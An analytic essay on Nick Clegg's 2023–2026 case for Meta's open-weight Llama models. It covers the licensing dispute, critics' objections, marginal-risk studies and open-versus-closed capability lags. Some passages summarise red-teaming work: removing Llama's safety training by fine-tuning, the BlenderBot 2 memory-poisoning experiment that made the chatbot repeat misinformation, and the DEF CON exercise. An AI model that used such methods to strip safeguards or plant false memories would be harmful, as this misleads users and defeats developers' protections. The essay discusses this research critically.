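# Nick Clegg's public case for open AI models at Meta, 2023–2025

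## Clegg's role at Meta and what "open" meant for Llama

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was president of global affairs at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, when the company began giving away its Llama family of AI language models. From July 2023 until January 2025, he defended that policy to governments and the press, arguing that open release made AI safer and spread its power more widely. Critics doubted both claims, and many also disputed Meta's description of Llama as open.

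Clegg lost his seat in Parliament in 2017 and joined Meta, then called Facebook, in late 2018. The company was dealing with the fallout of the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, according to eNCA's *Nick Clegg leaves Meta global policy team*. Data Center Dynamics' *Nick Clegg steps down as Meta's president of global affairs* reports that Clegg started as vice president for global affairs and communications and became president of global affairs in 2022. He helped set up the Oversight Board, an independent panel that rules on what Facebook may remove. The presidency put him in charge of policy, dealing with lawmakers and regulators and speaking for the company on political questions. He made the public case for how Meta released Llama, which other people built.

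Meta announced on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, that Clegg would step down. His deputy, Joel Kaplan, took over. Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg to Exit; Kaplan Promoted to Global Affairs Chief* (2025) described Kaplan as an executive "with staunch Republican ties". Clegg stayed a few months longer to hand over the work.

### Weights, downloads and API access

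Llama is a large language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text. To make one, engineers collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then have a network containing billions of adjustable numbers guess the next token in passage after passage. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the right tokens likelier. When training ends, the numbers stay as they are. The finished model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes this process in much the same way. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, Clegg said such models join dots in huge datasets of text and guess the next word.

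A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Finding them accounts for nearly all the expense. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, while a smaller model in the same family ran on one. Developers usually then fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a new purpose. Meta fine-tuned a version of Llama to hold conversations and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights, so anyone who has them can train the refusals away.

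A company can let outsiders use a model without giving them this power. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the owner's computers, and customers send it text and receive text back over the internet. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed API access and downloading on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, and compared what each level allows.

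An outsider with API access can study a model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes learn more from them than the owner has published. Researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models that way. Someone with the weights can also examine the network itself. Some owners let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but on the owners' machines and terms. Someone who has downloaded the model can retrain it for any purpose and, as Solaiman warned, can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters.

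The two arrangements also differ in who sees the user's data. The owner of an API can track users and watch for risky behaviour, which helps to catch abuse but obliges a hospital or a ministry to send its text to another organisation. A downloaded model can run on the user's own machines, and then nothing need reach Meta. (The largest models need hardware that few people own. Many users rent it from a cloud company, and their data goes there instead.)

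The starkest difference is that the owner of an API can cut off one customer or shut the service down for everyone, while nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a user who broke the terms could lose the licence and would then have to delete the model, but Meta had no technical means of forcing the deletion. When Llama 2 launched, Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* noted that the rules could prove tough to enforce once the code was out.

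### The Llama releases, 2023–2024

Meta announced the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It did not at first intend to make them available to everyone. The licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta decided case by case which academics, public bodies and industry laboratories would receive a copy. Meta said these limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

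The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted the model on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly with one another, Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Meta replied that it would continue its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). The BBC argued in July that the leak had already forced Meta's hand in some ways, which is hard to dispute. Meta had lost control of the first model, though it could still choose the terms for its next one.

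Other large developers were becoming less open. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four stages over nine months in 2019, studying possible harms as it went, and then offered GPT-3 through an API. Solaiman found the same trend across the industry, where more powerful language models and those from larger companies were more likely to be kept closed. By mid-2023 neither OpenAI's GPT-4 nor Google's PaLM was free to use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and its signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. National Technology News' *Openness around AI is 'the way forward'* mentioned the letter alongside the Financial Times article in which Clegg argued for openness that July.

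Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023. Meta (2023) made it free for research and commercial use, published the weights along with "starting code", and named Microsoft as its preferred partner, although Microsoft had also put billions of dollars into OpenAI. Amazon's cloud service and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, also carried it. The model was good but not among the best. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest version scored 68.9 on a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4, and less than half of GPT-4's score on a coding test. Meta did some stress-testing before release, and it delayed a version with 34 billion weights because it had not had time to test it properly.

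Llama 3 came out on 18 April 2024 and Llama 3.1 on 23 July. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights, and Meta called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model", with "frontier" meaning among the most capable models of the time. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, thought its test scores supported this claim and ranked it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clegg had reassured Axios a year earlier that Llama 2 did not belong with frontier models, but that reassurance did not apply to Llama 3.1. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is dated 25 September, and Llama 3.3, the last version before Clegg's departure, came out in December.

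### The dispute over "open source"

Meta and Clegg called these models open source. For decades, programmers had used that term to mean software that anyone may run, read, change and share for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition, objected to the label as soon as Llama 2 appeared.

Its complaint was about the licence. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for permission, which Meta could refuse. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, noted that the threshold seemed to cover Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat, and quoted an analyst who saw it as a way to keep large competitors from profiting from Meta's work. Licensees could not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other language model. They also had to follow an acceptable use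 policy that banned uses including terrorism, fraud, military work, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* rejected the whole approach, even though much of that list looks like ordinary prudence. The initiative's definition for software rules out discrimination against groups of users (point 5) and fields of activity (point 6), because nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. Linux, the best-known open source program, ended up in medical devices and rockets, and a ban on work with controlled substances or infrastructure could block valuable uses. The initiative accepted that Meta might wish to hold back competitors, and asked only that the company stop using the term "open source".

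EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models in full, similarly praised the release but called the "open source" label misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, correctly told Robison that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was "far more open" than other leading language models of recent years. A neutral term for Llama is "open-weight model", meaning a model whose weights anyone can download.

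Critics also complained that Meta disclosed too little about Llama 2's training data. For the first LLaMA, Meta's researchers had published a table showing each source's share: 67% from Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), 15% from a cleaned-up collection of similar material, and smaller portions from Wikipedia, the code-sharing site GitHub, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. The Llama 2 paper described the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", adding that none of it came from Meta's own products and that the team had tried to leave out sites full of personal information. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports of new Meta large language model, Llama 2*, Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds called the omission frustrating because it hid possible biases and made the release less useful. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary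 University of London thought it ruled the model out for some applications. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute questioned Meta's talk of democratising AI, given that the company had built the model behind closed doors.

Meta's stated reason for withholding the data was safety. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) doubted that safety was the only reason, and considered it almost certain that Meta had trained on Facebook and Instagram posts. The Llama 2 paper contradicts that guess, at least for Llama 2. The article also suggested copyright as a reason, which is more persuasive. The comedian Sarah Silverman had announced a suit against Meta and OpenAI over their training material about a week before Llama 2 came out, and a published list of sources would help a plaintiff.

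Definitions written for software did not settle what an AI developer has to disclose, and the Open Source Initiative issued a definition for AI on 28 October 2024. It requires that users have four freedoms and that developers supply three things that let users exercise them. Llama compares as follows.

| Requirement | Llama under Meta's terms |
|---|---|
| Use for any purpose, without asking permission | Fails. The use policy bars whole fields, and the largest companies must ask. |
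| Study the system and inspect its parts | Partly meets it. Anyone can examine the weights, but Meta does not describe the training data in full. |
| Modify for any purpose | Partly meets it. Users may alter the model and own their changes, within the use policy. |
| Share, changed or unchanged, for any purpose | Partly meets it. Users may pass copies on, but Meta's terms go with them. |
| Data information detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system | Fails. |
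| Complete code for training and running the system, under an approved licence | Fails. Meta supplied starting code under its own licence. |
| Weights, under approved terms | Meta supplies the weights, but its terms do not qualify. |

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* records that volunteers who tried out the definition also failed Llama 2, along with models from Microsoft, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Five models or model families passed, including EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's T5, so the standard was demanding but could be met. Later versions of Llama did little better. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) noted in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* that the Llama 3.1 license dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models. Meta kept the 700-million-user clause and the use policy. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's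 LLaMa license is still not Open Source* also objected that Meta's newer terms shut out people in the European Union.

Meta rejected the Open Source Initiative's definition the day it appeared. Spokesperson Faith Eischen said the company agreed with the initiative on many things but not on the definition, according to OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition*. "There is no single open source AI definition," the company said, adding that older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models.

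This has some merit when it comes to training data. Specialists did disagree, and some thought the initiative too lenient. It asks for a full description of the training data and a list of the public sources, but lets developers withhold material they cannot legally share, such as medical records. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the resulting definition terrible because, he argued, training data is to a model what source code is to a program. His stricter test would not have helped Meta, since he also regarded Llama as open source in name only. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, found that Llama also plainly failed the rival definition from the Linux Foundation, an industry body.

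Meta's reply also did not address the older objection, dating from July 2023, to the limits on who may use Llama and for what. That objection was based on rules for software that predate language models. Meta could have met it by changing the licence, without disclosing any training data.

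## What Clegg argued and how critics replied

Clegg set out his case in the Financial Times a week before Meta released Llama 2, and repeated and extended it over the next fourteen months. He argued that outsiders make a model safer by finding its faults, that existing models were too weak to be very dangerous, and that others were releasing models anyway. He also said openness would spread power among companies and countries. These claims require different kinds of evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

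### Outside scrutiny and the example of software

In the article, Clegg rejected the "mistaken assumption" that publishing source code or weights makes a system more vulnerable. In a passage that Social Media Today quoted, he argued that outside developers and researchers can find problems that "teams holed up inside company silos" would take much longer to notice. The company can then correct them, as he said Meta had done with its BlenderBot chatbot. By this reasoning, a model should become safer if everyone can inspect it, not only its owner.

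Several academics who commented on Llama 2 for the Science Media Centre agreed that access helps scrutiny. Duc Pham, a professor of engineering at the University of Birmingham, welcomed the model and thought its openness "should promote verifiability and eventually trust". Daniel Chávez Heras of King's College London, who was sceptical about Meta's motives, said researchers were enthusiastic because they could study the inner workings of such models as well as their outputs. Pham's "eventually" is sensible, because somebody still has to check the model and the developer has to act on what they find.

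Clegg used the history of software to argue that faults found in open models would also get fixed. He made this argument most fully at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. The talk was probably in September 2024, since a questioner mentioned that Australia had just announced plans to ban children from social media. In the transcript, *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, he said that the cybersecurity industry and encryption both depend on open-source technology, and that Linux had beaten Microsoft. "Open-source always wins out," he said. He added that it also appeared to be safe over time, because everyone could look for holes and no single company had to "patch and mend" its own secret system.

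When somebody finds a security hole in Linux, programmers locate the faulty lines and publish a corrected version. Most people who run Linux install it because the hole puts their own machines at risk. Nobody can recall the old copies, but anyone who wants protection can install the new version.

To fix a language model, its developer usually has to train it further, check whether the bad behaviour has gone, and publish new weights, because there are no faulty lines of code to correct. The old weights stay on the computers of everyone who downloaded them. Clegg's comparison works well for a fault such as a tendency to repeat misinformation, because most users will want the new version. But if the fault is that the model writes fraudulent emails when asked, a fraudster will keep the old version, and the victims can't prevent that.

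Encryption is a weaker comparison. Experts can safely publish an encryption method because its security depends on a key that each user keeps secret. An open-weight model has no such key to protect its refusals.

Open source does not always win, either. Later in the same conversation, Clegg called Apple's iOS and Google's Android the "two chokepoints in the modern internet." Apple keeps most of iOS closed. Google publishes much of Android's code, yet Clegg still counted Android as a chokepoint, which suggests that open code does not by itself disperse power.

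### "Quite stupid" models and the time for guardrails

The day after Llama 2 came out, Clegg told the BBC's Today programme that warnings about existential threats concerned models that could think for themselves and reproduce, which did not yet exist. He said the models Meta was releasing were "quite stupid" and had "no innate autonomous intelligence at all" (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*). He had already argued in the Financial Times that there was time to develop both the technology and the guardrails, because people were "still in the foothills debating the perils we might find at the mountaintop".

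Dame Wendy Hall, co-chair of the British government's AI Review, said that Meta's model could not be regulated and compared its release to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called this "complete hyperbole", as The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* reported. He was right to reject the comparison, at least for Llama 2, which was well behind the best models then available. He told Axios that tests of its responses on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" issues, which Meta could easily mitigate. But that reply did not address Hall's claim that the model could not be regulated.

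Oli Buckley, a cyber security specialist at the University of East Anglia, used the nuclear comparison more carefully. He did not expect killer robots in the near future, but he said the authorities can at least identify people buying the parts for a nuclear weapon, whereas "it's much harder to identify who is exploiting AI for something untoward". Downloadable models make this harder still, because the developer never sees what users ask them to do.

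Buckley's objection applies even to a model that isn't very clever, because a fraudster supplies the plan and the intention and needs the model only to write competently. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey said that AI-enabled spam, phishing and fake imagery were already rising. Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, agreed with Clegg that Llama 2 was limited, but considered those limits dangerous because the model would misbehave in unfamiliar situations, so nobody should trust it with tasks such as running bank accounts. Clegg conceded part of this to Axios, saying that "you can't predict or litigate for all downstream uses".

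He also accepted that his argument might not always hold, writing in the Financial Times that if much more powerful systems became plausible, "they may necessitate a different response". At Chatham House more than a year later, he did not say what that response would be or which abilities would require it. By then Meta had released Llama 3.1 and called it frontier-level, and Clegg was still describing the technology as "way more stupid and rudimentary than people think".

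City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can't be kept in the 'clammy hands'* reports on an April 2024 event at Meta's London offices, where Clegg accepted that guardrails should develop alongside the technology. But he criticised regulators' "rather crude rule of thumb" that models above a certain size should face greater disclosure, because a small model fine-tuned for a particular purpose might deserve more scrutiny than a large one. This is a good point about regulation, but it is awkward for Meta because anyone with Llama's weights could make such a model without telling the company.

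Around the time of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Clegg compared fears about AI to past moral panics over radio, video games and the bicycle. He recalled predictions that automation would by then have eliminated truck drivers, but the United States had a shortage of them. He complained of a "Dutch auction" in which people competed to describe the most outlandish risks, according to Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. These examples give reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Clegg's own forecast that there was time to prepare.

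His complaint about the politics of the summit was more persuasive. At Chatham House he recalled asking Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, whether two days of coverage of AI's dangers had made an ordinary voter keener on the technology or more afraid of it. Clegg thought governments should also explain the benefits, such as faster medical diagnosis and new antibiotics.

### Whether Meta had a choice

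Clegg's second answer to Hall was that companies were not at a "T-junction" where they could choose whether to release models openly, because "models are being open-sourced all the time already". If people can already download something similar, withholding Llama would prevent little harm. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could do without it.

That is a reasonable defence of a model no better than its open rivals. Anthony Cohn agreed that other open models were available and called the release "interesting but not game changing". But he thought Llama 2 was probably among the most powerful of them, and Armstrong thought it was probably the most powerful. The further ahead Llama 2 was, the less the availability of other models justified releasing it. Each release also makes the available models more capable, so a company could use this argument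 to justify a long series of small advances without ever defending the total increase in capability.

Some developers did choose differently. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that opening up AI models was "just not wise", and OpenAI kept its leading models behind an API. Clegg's T-junction remark shows that OpenAI could not stop open release by itself, but Sutskever could still have been right that releasing more open models was unwise.

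Meta also held some models back. Clegg told the Today programme that the company had not released Voicebox, its speech model. Cohn thought this was probably a good idea because of the model's greater potential for damaging misuse. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, also said at the April 2024 event that Meta was withholding a speech generator because the potential for misuse was "too great" at that point. Axios noted that Clegg had also accepted in his Financial Times article that safety sometimes requires a closed model.

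These concessions make Clegg's position more sensible and less sweeping. If the danger of misuse can justify keeping a speech model closed, then openness is not safer as a general rule, and a developer must weigh each model separately. Clegg explained publicly why Llama 2 was safe to release openly, but he said little about how Meta would recognise a language model that was too dangerous to release that way.

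Reports of the BBC interview differ on how safe he claimed Llama 2 was. The Irish Times, using a Press Association report, paraphrased him as saying that it was safer than any other large language model available on the internet, which would include closed ones such as OpenAI's. Taylor quoted him as saying that Meta's models were "safer than any of the other A.I. LLMs which have been open-sourced". The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, and the claim in it is narrower. Even that claim can apply only to the model as Meta supplied it, since users could alter their copies.

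### Spreading power among companies and countries

Clegg argued against leaving control of AI to the very few companies that can afford to build it. At Chatham House he said Meta was spending around $40 billion on new AI data capacity that year, though he said he might need to check the figure. In April 2024 he said AI would shape how people communicate online for generations, and the idea of leaving it in the "clammy hands" of a few rich Californian companies was "not going to stick". Releasing the models would let others build on them. In the Financial Times he had promised businesses, start-ups and researchers "access to tools they could never build themselves", according to National Technology News.

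Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind professor of machine learning at Cambridge, shared the worry. He said public debate had mainly featured arguments that only large technology companies could control AI. If that were true, he said, it would be "very disturbing", because a few organisations "with no democratic accountability" would police the information society. He thought the people making these arguments had captured British policy remarkably fast, and that Meta's announcement should at least make people aware of other possible futures. Pham welcomed Llama because it added competition. Maria Liakata expected it to help small companies and academics with small budgets.

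Mhairi Aitken doubted that Meta was "democratising" AI. She said that doing so would require public discussion, before a model's release, of whose data goes into it, how people may use it and what safeguards they need. She feared that wider access would bring developers new profits while marginalised communities suffered the worst effects.

Clegg and Aitken were using the word for different things. When he said at Chatham House that open source "democratises the technology", he meant that many people could use and adapt it. Llama clearly did that, and Clegg said that people had downloaded its various versions around 350 million times. Aitken meant that the public should have a say in decisions, and on those Meta kept control. It chose the training data and the licence terms, and it could decide not to release the next model. Lawrence's concern about accountability therefore applies to Meta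 too, as one of the well-heeled Californian companies. (Clegg stressed that it was much smaller than Microsoft, Amazon or Google by market value.)

In his case to governments, Clegg said that with a downloaded copy of Llama, "none of the data goes back to us", so they could use it for sensitive work in the health service, intelligence or defence. He argued that Britain had no prospect of building its own foundation models, the large general models that underlie AI products, as fast as developers elsewhere. He concluded that it would be "mad" for the country not to champion open source.

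The technical premise is correct, and it is the best part of Clegg's case. But he was wrong to say that open source gave users "complete sovereignty". A country that runs Llama on its own machines controls its data and its copy of the model, but it depends on Meta for a better version. It also has to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which at the time prohibited military work and espionage, and Clegg had just recommended two uses close to these.

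He also linked sovereignty to Meta's wish to train its models on British and European data. He argued that models needed this data to understand local language and history, and that the European Union appeared to be preventing companies from using even public data for training. Europeans would end up with "hand me down AI models from California", he said. Britain, which still had much the same privacy law, could be "more nimble". That may be good advice, but a model trained in California on British data would still be Californian.

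### Meta's commercial interest

Clegg said at Chatham House that developers spend billions on these models and want the money back, and he called charging for API access "a totally legitimate business choice". He said Meta gave its models away "partly because we feel we can afford to", since selling access to them was not crucial to its business.

Chávez Heras saw Llama as an attempt to draw outside researchers and developers to Meta's models, so that their work would benefit Meta instead of its rivals. He warned against mistaking this for "democratic idealism" and called it a "strategic brain grab designed to compete". Rogoyski thought that Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. It also had data from more than two billion users, so it might not need to keep its models to itself as long as it led on training data.

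People on the other side of the debate had interests too. Hogg reported that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had suggested that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with open models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat, which did not fit a theory of corporate conspiracy. Hinton's example is a fair answer to any claim that the warnings were all commercially motivated, but it does little to explain why companies lobbied as they did.

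Meta's motives do not make Clegg's arguments false. A hospital that runs Llama locally keeps its data private, whatever Meta hoped to gain. The motives matter more to anyone planning to rely on future releases, since a company that gives models away because it can afford to may stop when they become more expensive or when it finds a way to sell them.

### What Clegg kept and changed by 2026

Clegg left Meta in 2025 but continued to play down the most dramatic fears about AI. In October, Lester (2026) reported in *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick Clegg* that Clegg dismissed as "just nonsense" the idea that AI would become a Terminator-style robot and "zap us all". In 2023 he had based that confidence largely on the limits of existing models. Models have since become far more capable, so he now needs a different argument for the same conclusion.

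He also kept making the sovereignty argument, but no longer centred it on Llama. In City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* (2026), he described "an astonishing level of over-reliance on American tech" and recommended open models that could run on domestic infrastructure. "The leading open source models are now all Chinese," he said, adding that he would not be "particularly squeamish" about using them. They might give poor answers about Tiananmen Square, he said, but a country could run them for free and customise them. This argument is consistent with what he said at Chatham House, and harder to dismiss as advertising for Meta. It also confirms the weakness in the earlier version, since a country that had relied on Llama would now be looking elsewhere for the best open model.

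His tone about American companies had hardened. He told Dunn (2026), in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, that his time in Silicon Valley had left him "somewhat radicalised", and that Britain and Europe depended on American technology to a degree incompatible with "basic sovereignty". He still did not regret that the government he served in had let Google buy the British AI company DeepMind in 2014. He had also joined the board of Nscale, a data centre company that plans a large "sovereign" AI site in Essex and could expect to profit if Britain ran more models at home.

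Clegg's larger change was on regulation. In 2023 he had proposed that companies agree on shared principles, publish more about their systems and submit to stress-testing, and before Bletchley he warned against regulating too early. In *How to Save the Internet*, an interview with Thought Economics after he left Meta, he called the view that all regulation holds back innovation "ludicrous". He went further at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, saying that voluntary action by AI companies was "not going to work". According to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026), he said they could not expect to "carry on marking" their own homework for another decade or two. He wanted baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company, and predicted that an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI would otherwise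 get worse. He remained scathing about the European Union's AI Act, which he called a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers had drafted it before ChatGPT and then added new parts.

He also described a "power paradox" in which generative AI empowers each individual but needs so much capital that it concentrates power in very few hands. In 2023 and 2024 he had offered open release as the answer to that concentration. Three years after Llama 2 he still recommended open models, but he no longer presented them as enough on their own.

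Clegg added that his baseline standards would not necessarily include testing before release. Such standards might be adequate for a model behind an API. Testing an open-weight model after release can warn people about a danger, but by then the developer can't withdraw the model.

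## What tests and studies show about the safety claim

Clegg gave one example of outside scrutiny making a Meta model safer. Social Media Today quoted him as saying that researchers had found that BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, "could be tricked into remembering misinformation", and that BlenderBot 3 was more resistant "as a result". He did not name the researchers, but the description fits an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia, which Atkins, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023).

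### The BlenderBot experiment

BlenderBot 2 had a long-term memory. A small model determined whether to store a summary of each message, and the chatbot looked up the five most relevant summaries before replying. The small model had learned to store personal details, such as a favourite ice cream. Atkins and colleagues gave the memory system 7,178 statements about COVID-19 from tweets and headlines, and it stored about 5% of them. When they put a remark about ice cream before each statement, it stored 93%.

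The researchers then paired 15 false or misleading claims, such as that the Earth is flat, with ten personal remarks. The chatbot stored the claim in 114 of the 150 combinations. To test whether it would repeat stored claims, they ran 12,890 automated conversations, with a long stretch of unrelated chat before a question on the subject. Without internet search, 59% of replies contained misinformation when the claim was in memory, compared with 13% when it was not. With search, the figures were 51% and 20%. One researcher labelled all the replies, which is a weakness, but a few doubtful labels could not explain differences this large.

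The BlenderBot tests support Clegg's claim that openness helps outsiders find faults. Because Meta had published BlenderBot 2, outsiders could run it thousands of times on their own machines and see exactly what it stored. They could not do this with the largest version of BlenderBot 3, which was too big for their equipment, so they chatted with it on Meta's website. The false claims that had worked on BlenderBot 2 failed on this version, probably because of a filter for sensitive topics, but less familiar falsehoods still got through, including one about Michael Bay's films.

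Clegg's "as a result" is doubtful because Meta's paper on BlenderBot 3 dates from August 2022 and the Macquarie paper did not appear until April 2023. The researchers may have warned Meta earlier, but they described the new filter without claiming credit for it.

### Stress-testing before and after release

Clegg also told the BBC that 350 people had spent several months stress-testing Meta's models, according to The Irish Times. The Llama 2 paper says the group included employees, contract workers and outside suppliers, among them specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. The testers tried to get forbidden answers, Meta trained the model further on what they found, and the testers tried again. For the smallest model, successful prompts fell from 1.8 per tester per hour to 0.45, or from about one every half hour to less than one every two hours.

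That is a real improvement, but openness did not cause it. The testers worked for Meta before the release, and a company that keeps its weights private can also hire testers.

The public test at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, was more independent. In August 2023, visitors tried to make models from eight developers misbehave, for example by revealing a hidden credit card number or stating falsehoods. The organisers later counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. Many attempts succeeded. Axios had reported that Meta would submit its Llama models, but the organisers kept the models anonymous, so little can be learned about Llama from the results. OpenAI and Anthropic took part without releasing their weights, which shows that a developer can invite thousands of strangers to look for faults and still keep control of its model.

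Both exercises tested models as their developers supplied them. Outside researchers later found that people with the weights could remove Llama 2's safety training. A low rate of forbidden answers in the original model doesn't show that a copy altered this way is safe, because the risk then depends on how much the model could help someone do harm if it refused nothing.

Meta's researchers wrote that they had tested whether the models could help produce weapons, and that the findings were marginal. That test is more relevant to an open release than the hourly count.

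### Marginal risk

The danger from an altered model also depends on its marginal risk, and Sayash Kapoor and colleagues built a method for assessing that in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), list its six steps, which might go as follows for fraudulent email:

1. Specify the threat: who is sending the emails, whom they target and what the model contributes.
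2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals can already write such emails themselves or use a closed chatbot.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on payments.
4. Look for evidence that open weights increase the damage beyond this level.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. They judged the risk low for automated searches for software security holes because people had experience with earlier tools of that kind. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2024, but it did not prove safety. They asked for more research because the risk would change as models and defences did.

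The US government reached a similar view. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, published its report on open weights on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it against defined thresholds and be ready to act. This helped Clegg's case, though the NTIA's support for continued release was conditional on that monitoring.

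The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, also warned that small marginal risks can add up. If ten successive models each raise a risk by 5%, together they raise it by more than 60%. The panel proposed first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then measuring each release against that limit. It added that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improved.

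The 2026 edition said that open-weight models help researchers and people with few resources, but it raised the same concerns as the critics, that released models cannot be recalled, that their safeguards can be removed and that their misuse cannot be traced.

### What the biology trials measured

Researchers can measure some of this added risk by giving one group of people AI models and another only the internet. Hong and colleagues did this in a physical laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups with similarly little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. About 5% of the group with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance can easily explain.

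The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A dramatic effect is therefore unlikely, but AI help could do anything from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

Models were evidently much better at helping novices answer questions and write code than at helping them do hands-on laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on some tests novices with access approached or beat human experts. The exception was a long-form virology exercise, where novices with and without access scored about the same.

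Hong's trial supports Clegg's view of Llama 2. If the much stronger models of mid-2025 gave novices so little help in the laboratory, Llama 2 is unlikely to have given them more. The trial is weaker evidence about open release in general. The researchers compared AI with the internet, not a downloadable model with a closed one. They also studied novices, whereas a trained biologist might gain more from the same advice. And users can keep a downloaded model for years, retraining it or combining it with better tools.

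### How far open models trail closed ones

Clegg wrote in July 2023 that there was time for guardrails to develop alongside the technology. How much time there is depends partly on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, defenders can prepare for when anyone can download a model that has it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, which supports Meta's description of it as frontier-level. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was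 177 days behind.

Other measures show longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be training their models on the public questions or similar material.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared release dates to estimate how far open-weight models trail the most advanced models in hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a figure near the top of AISI's newer range, using GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

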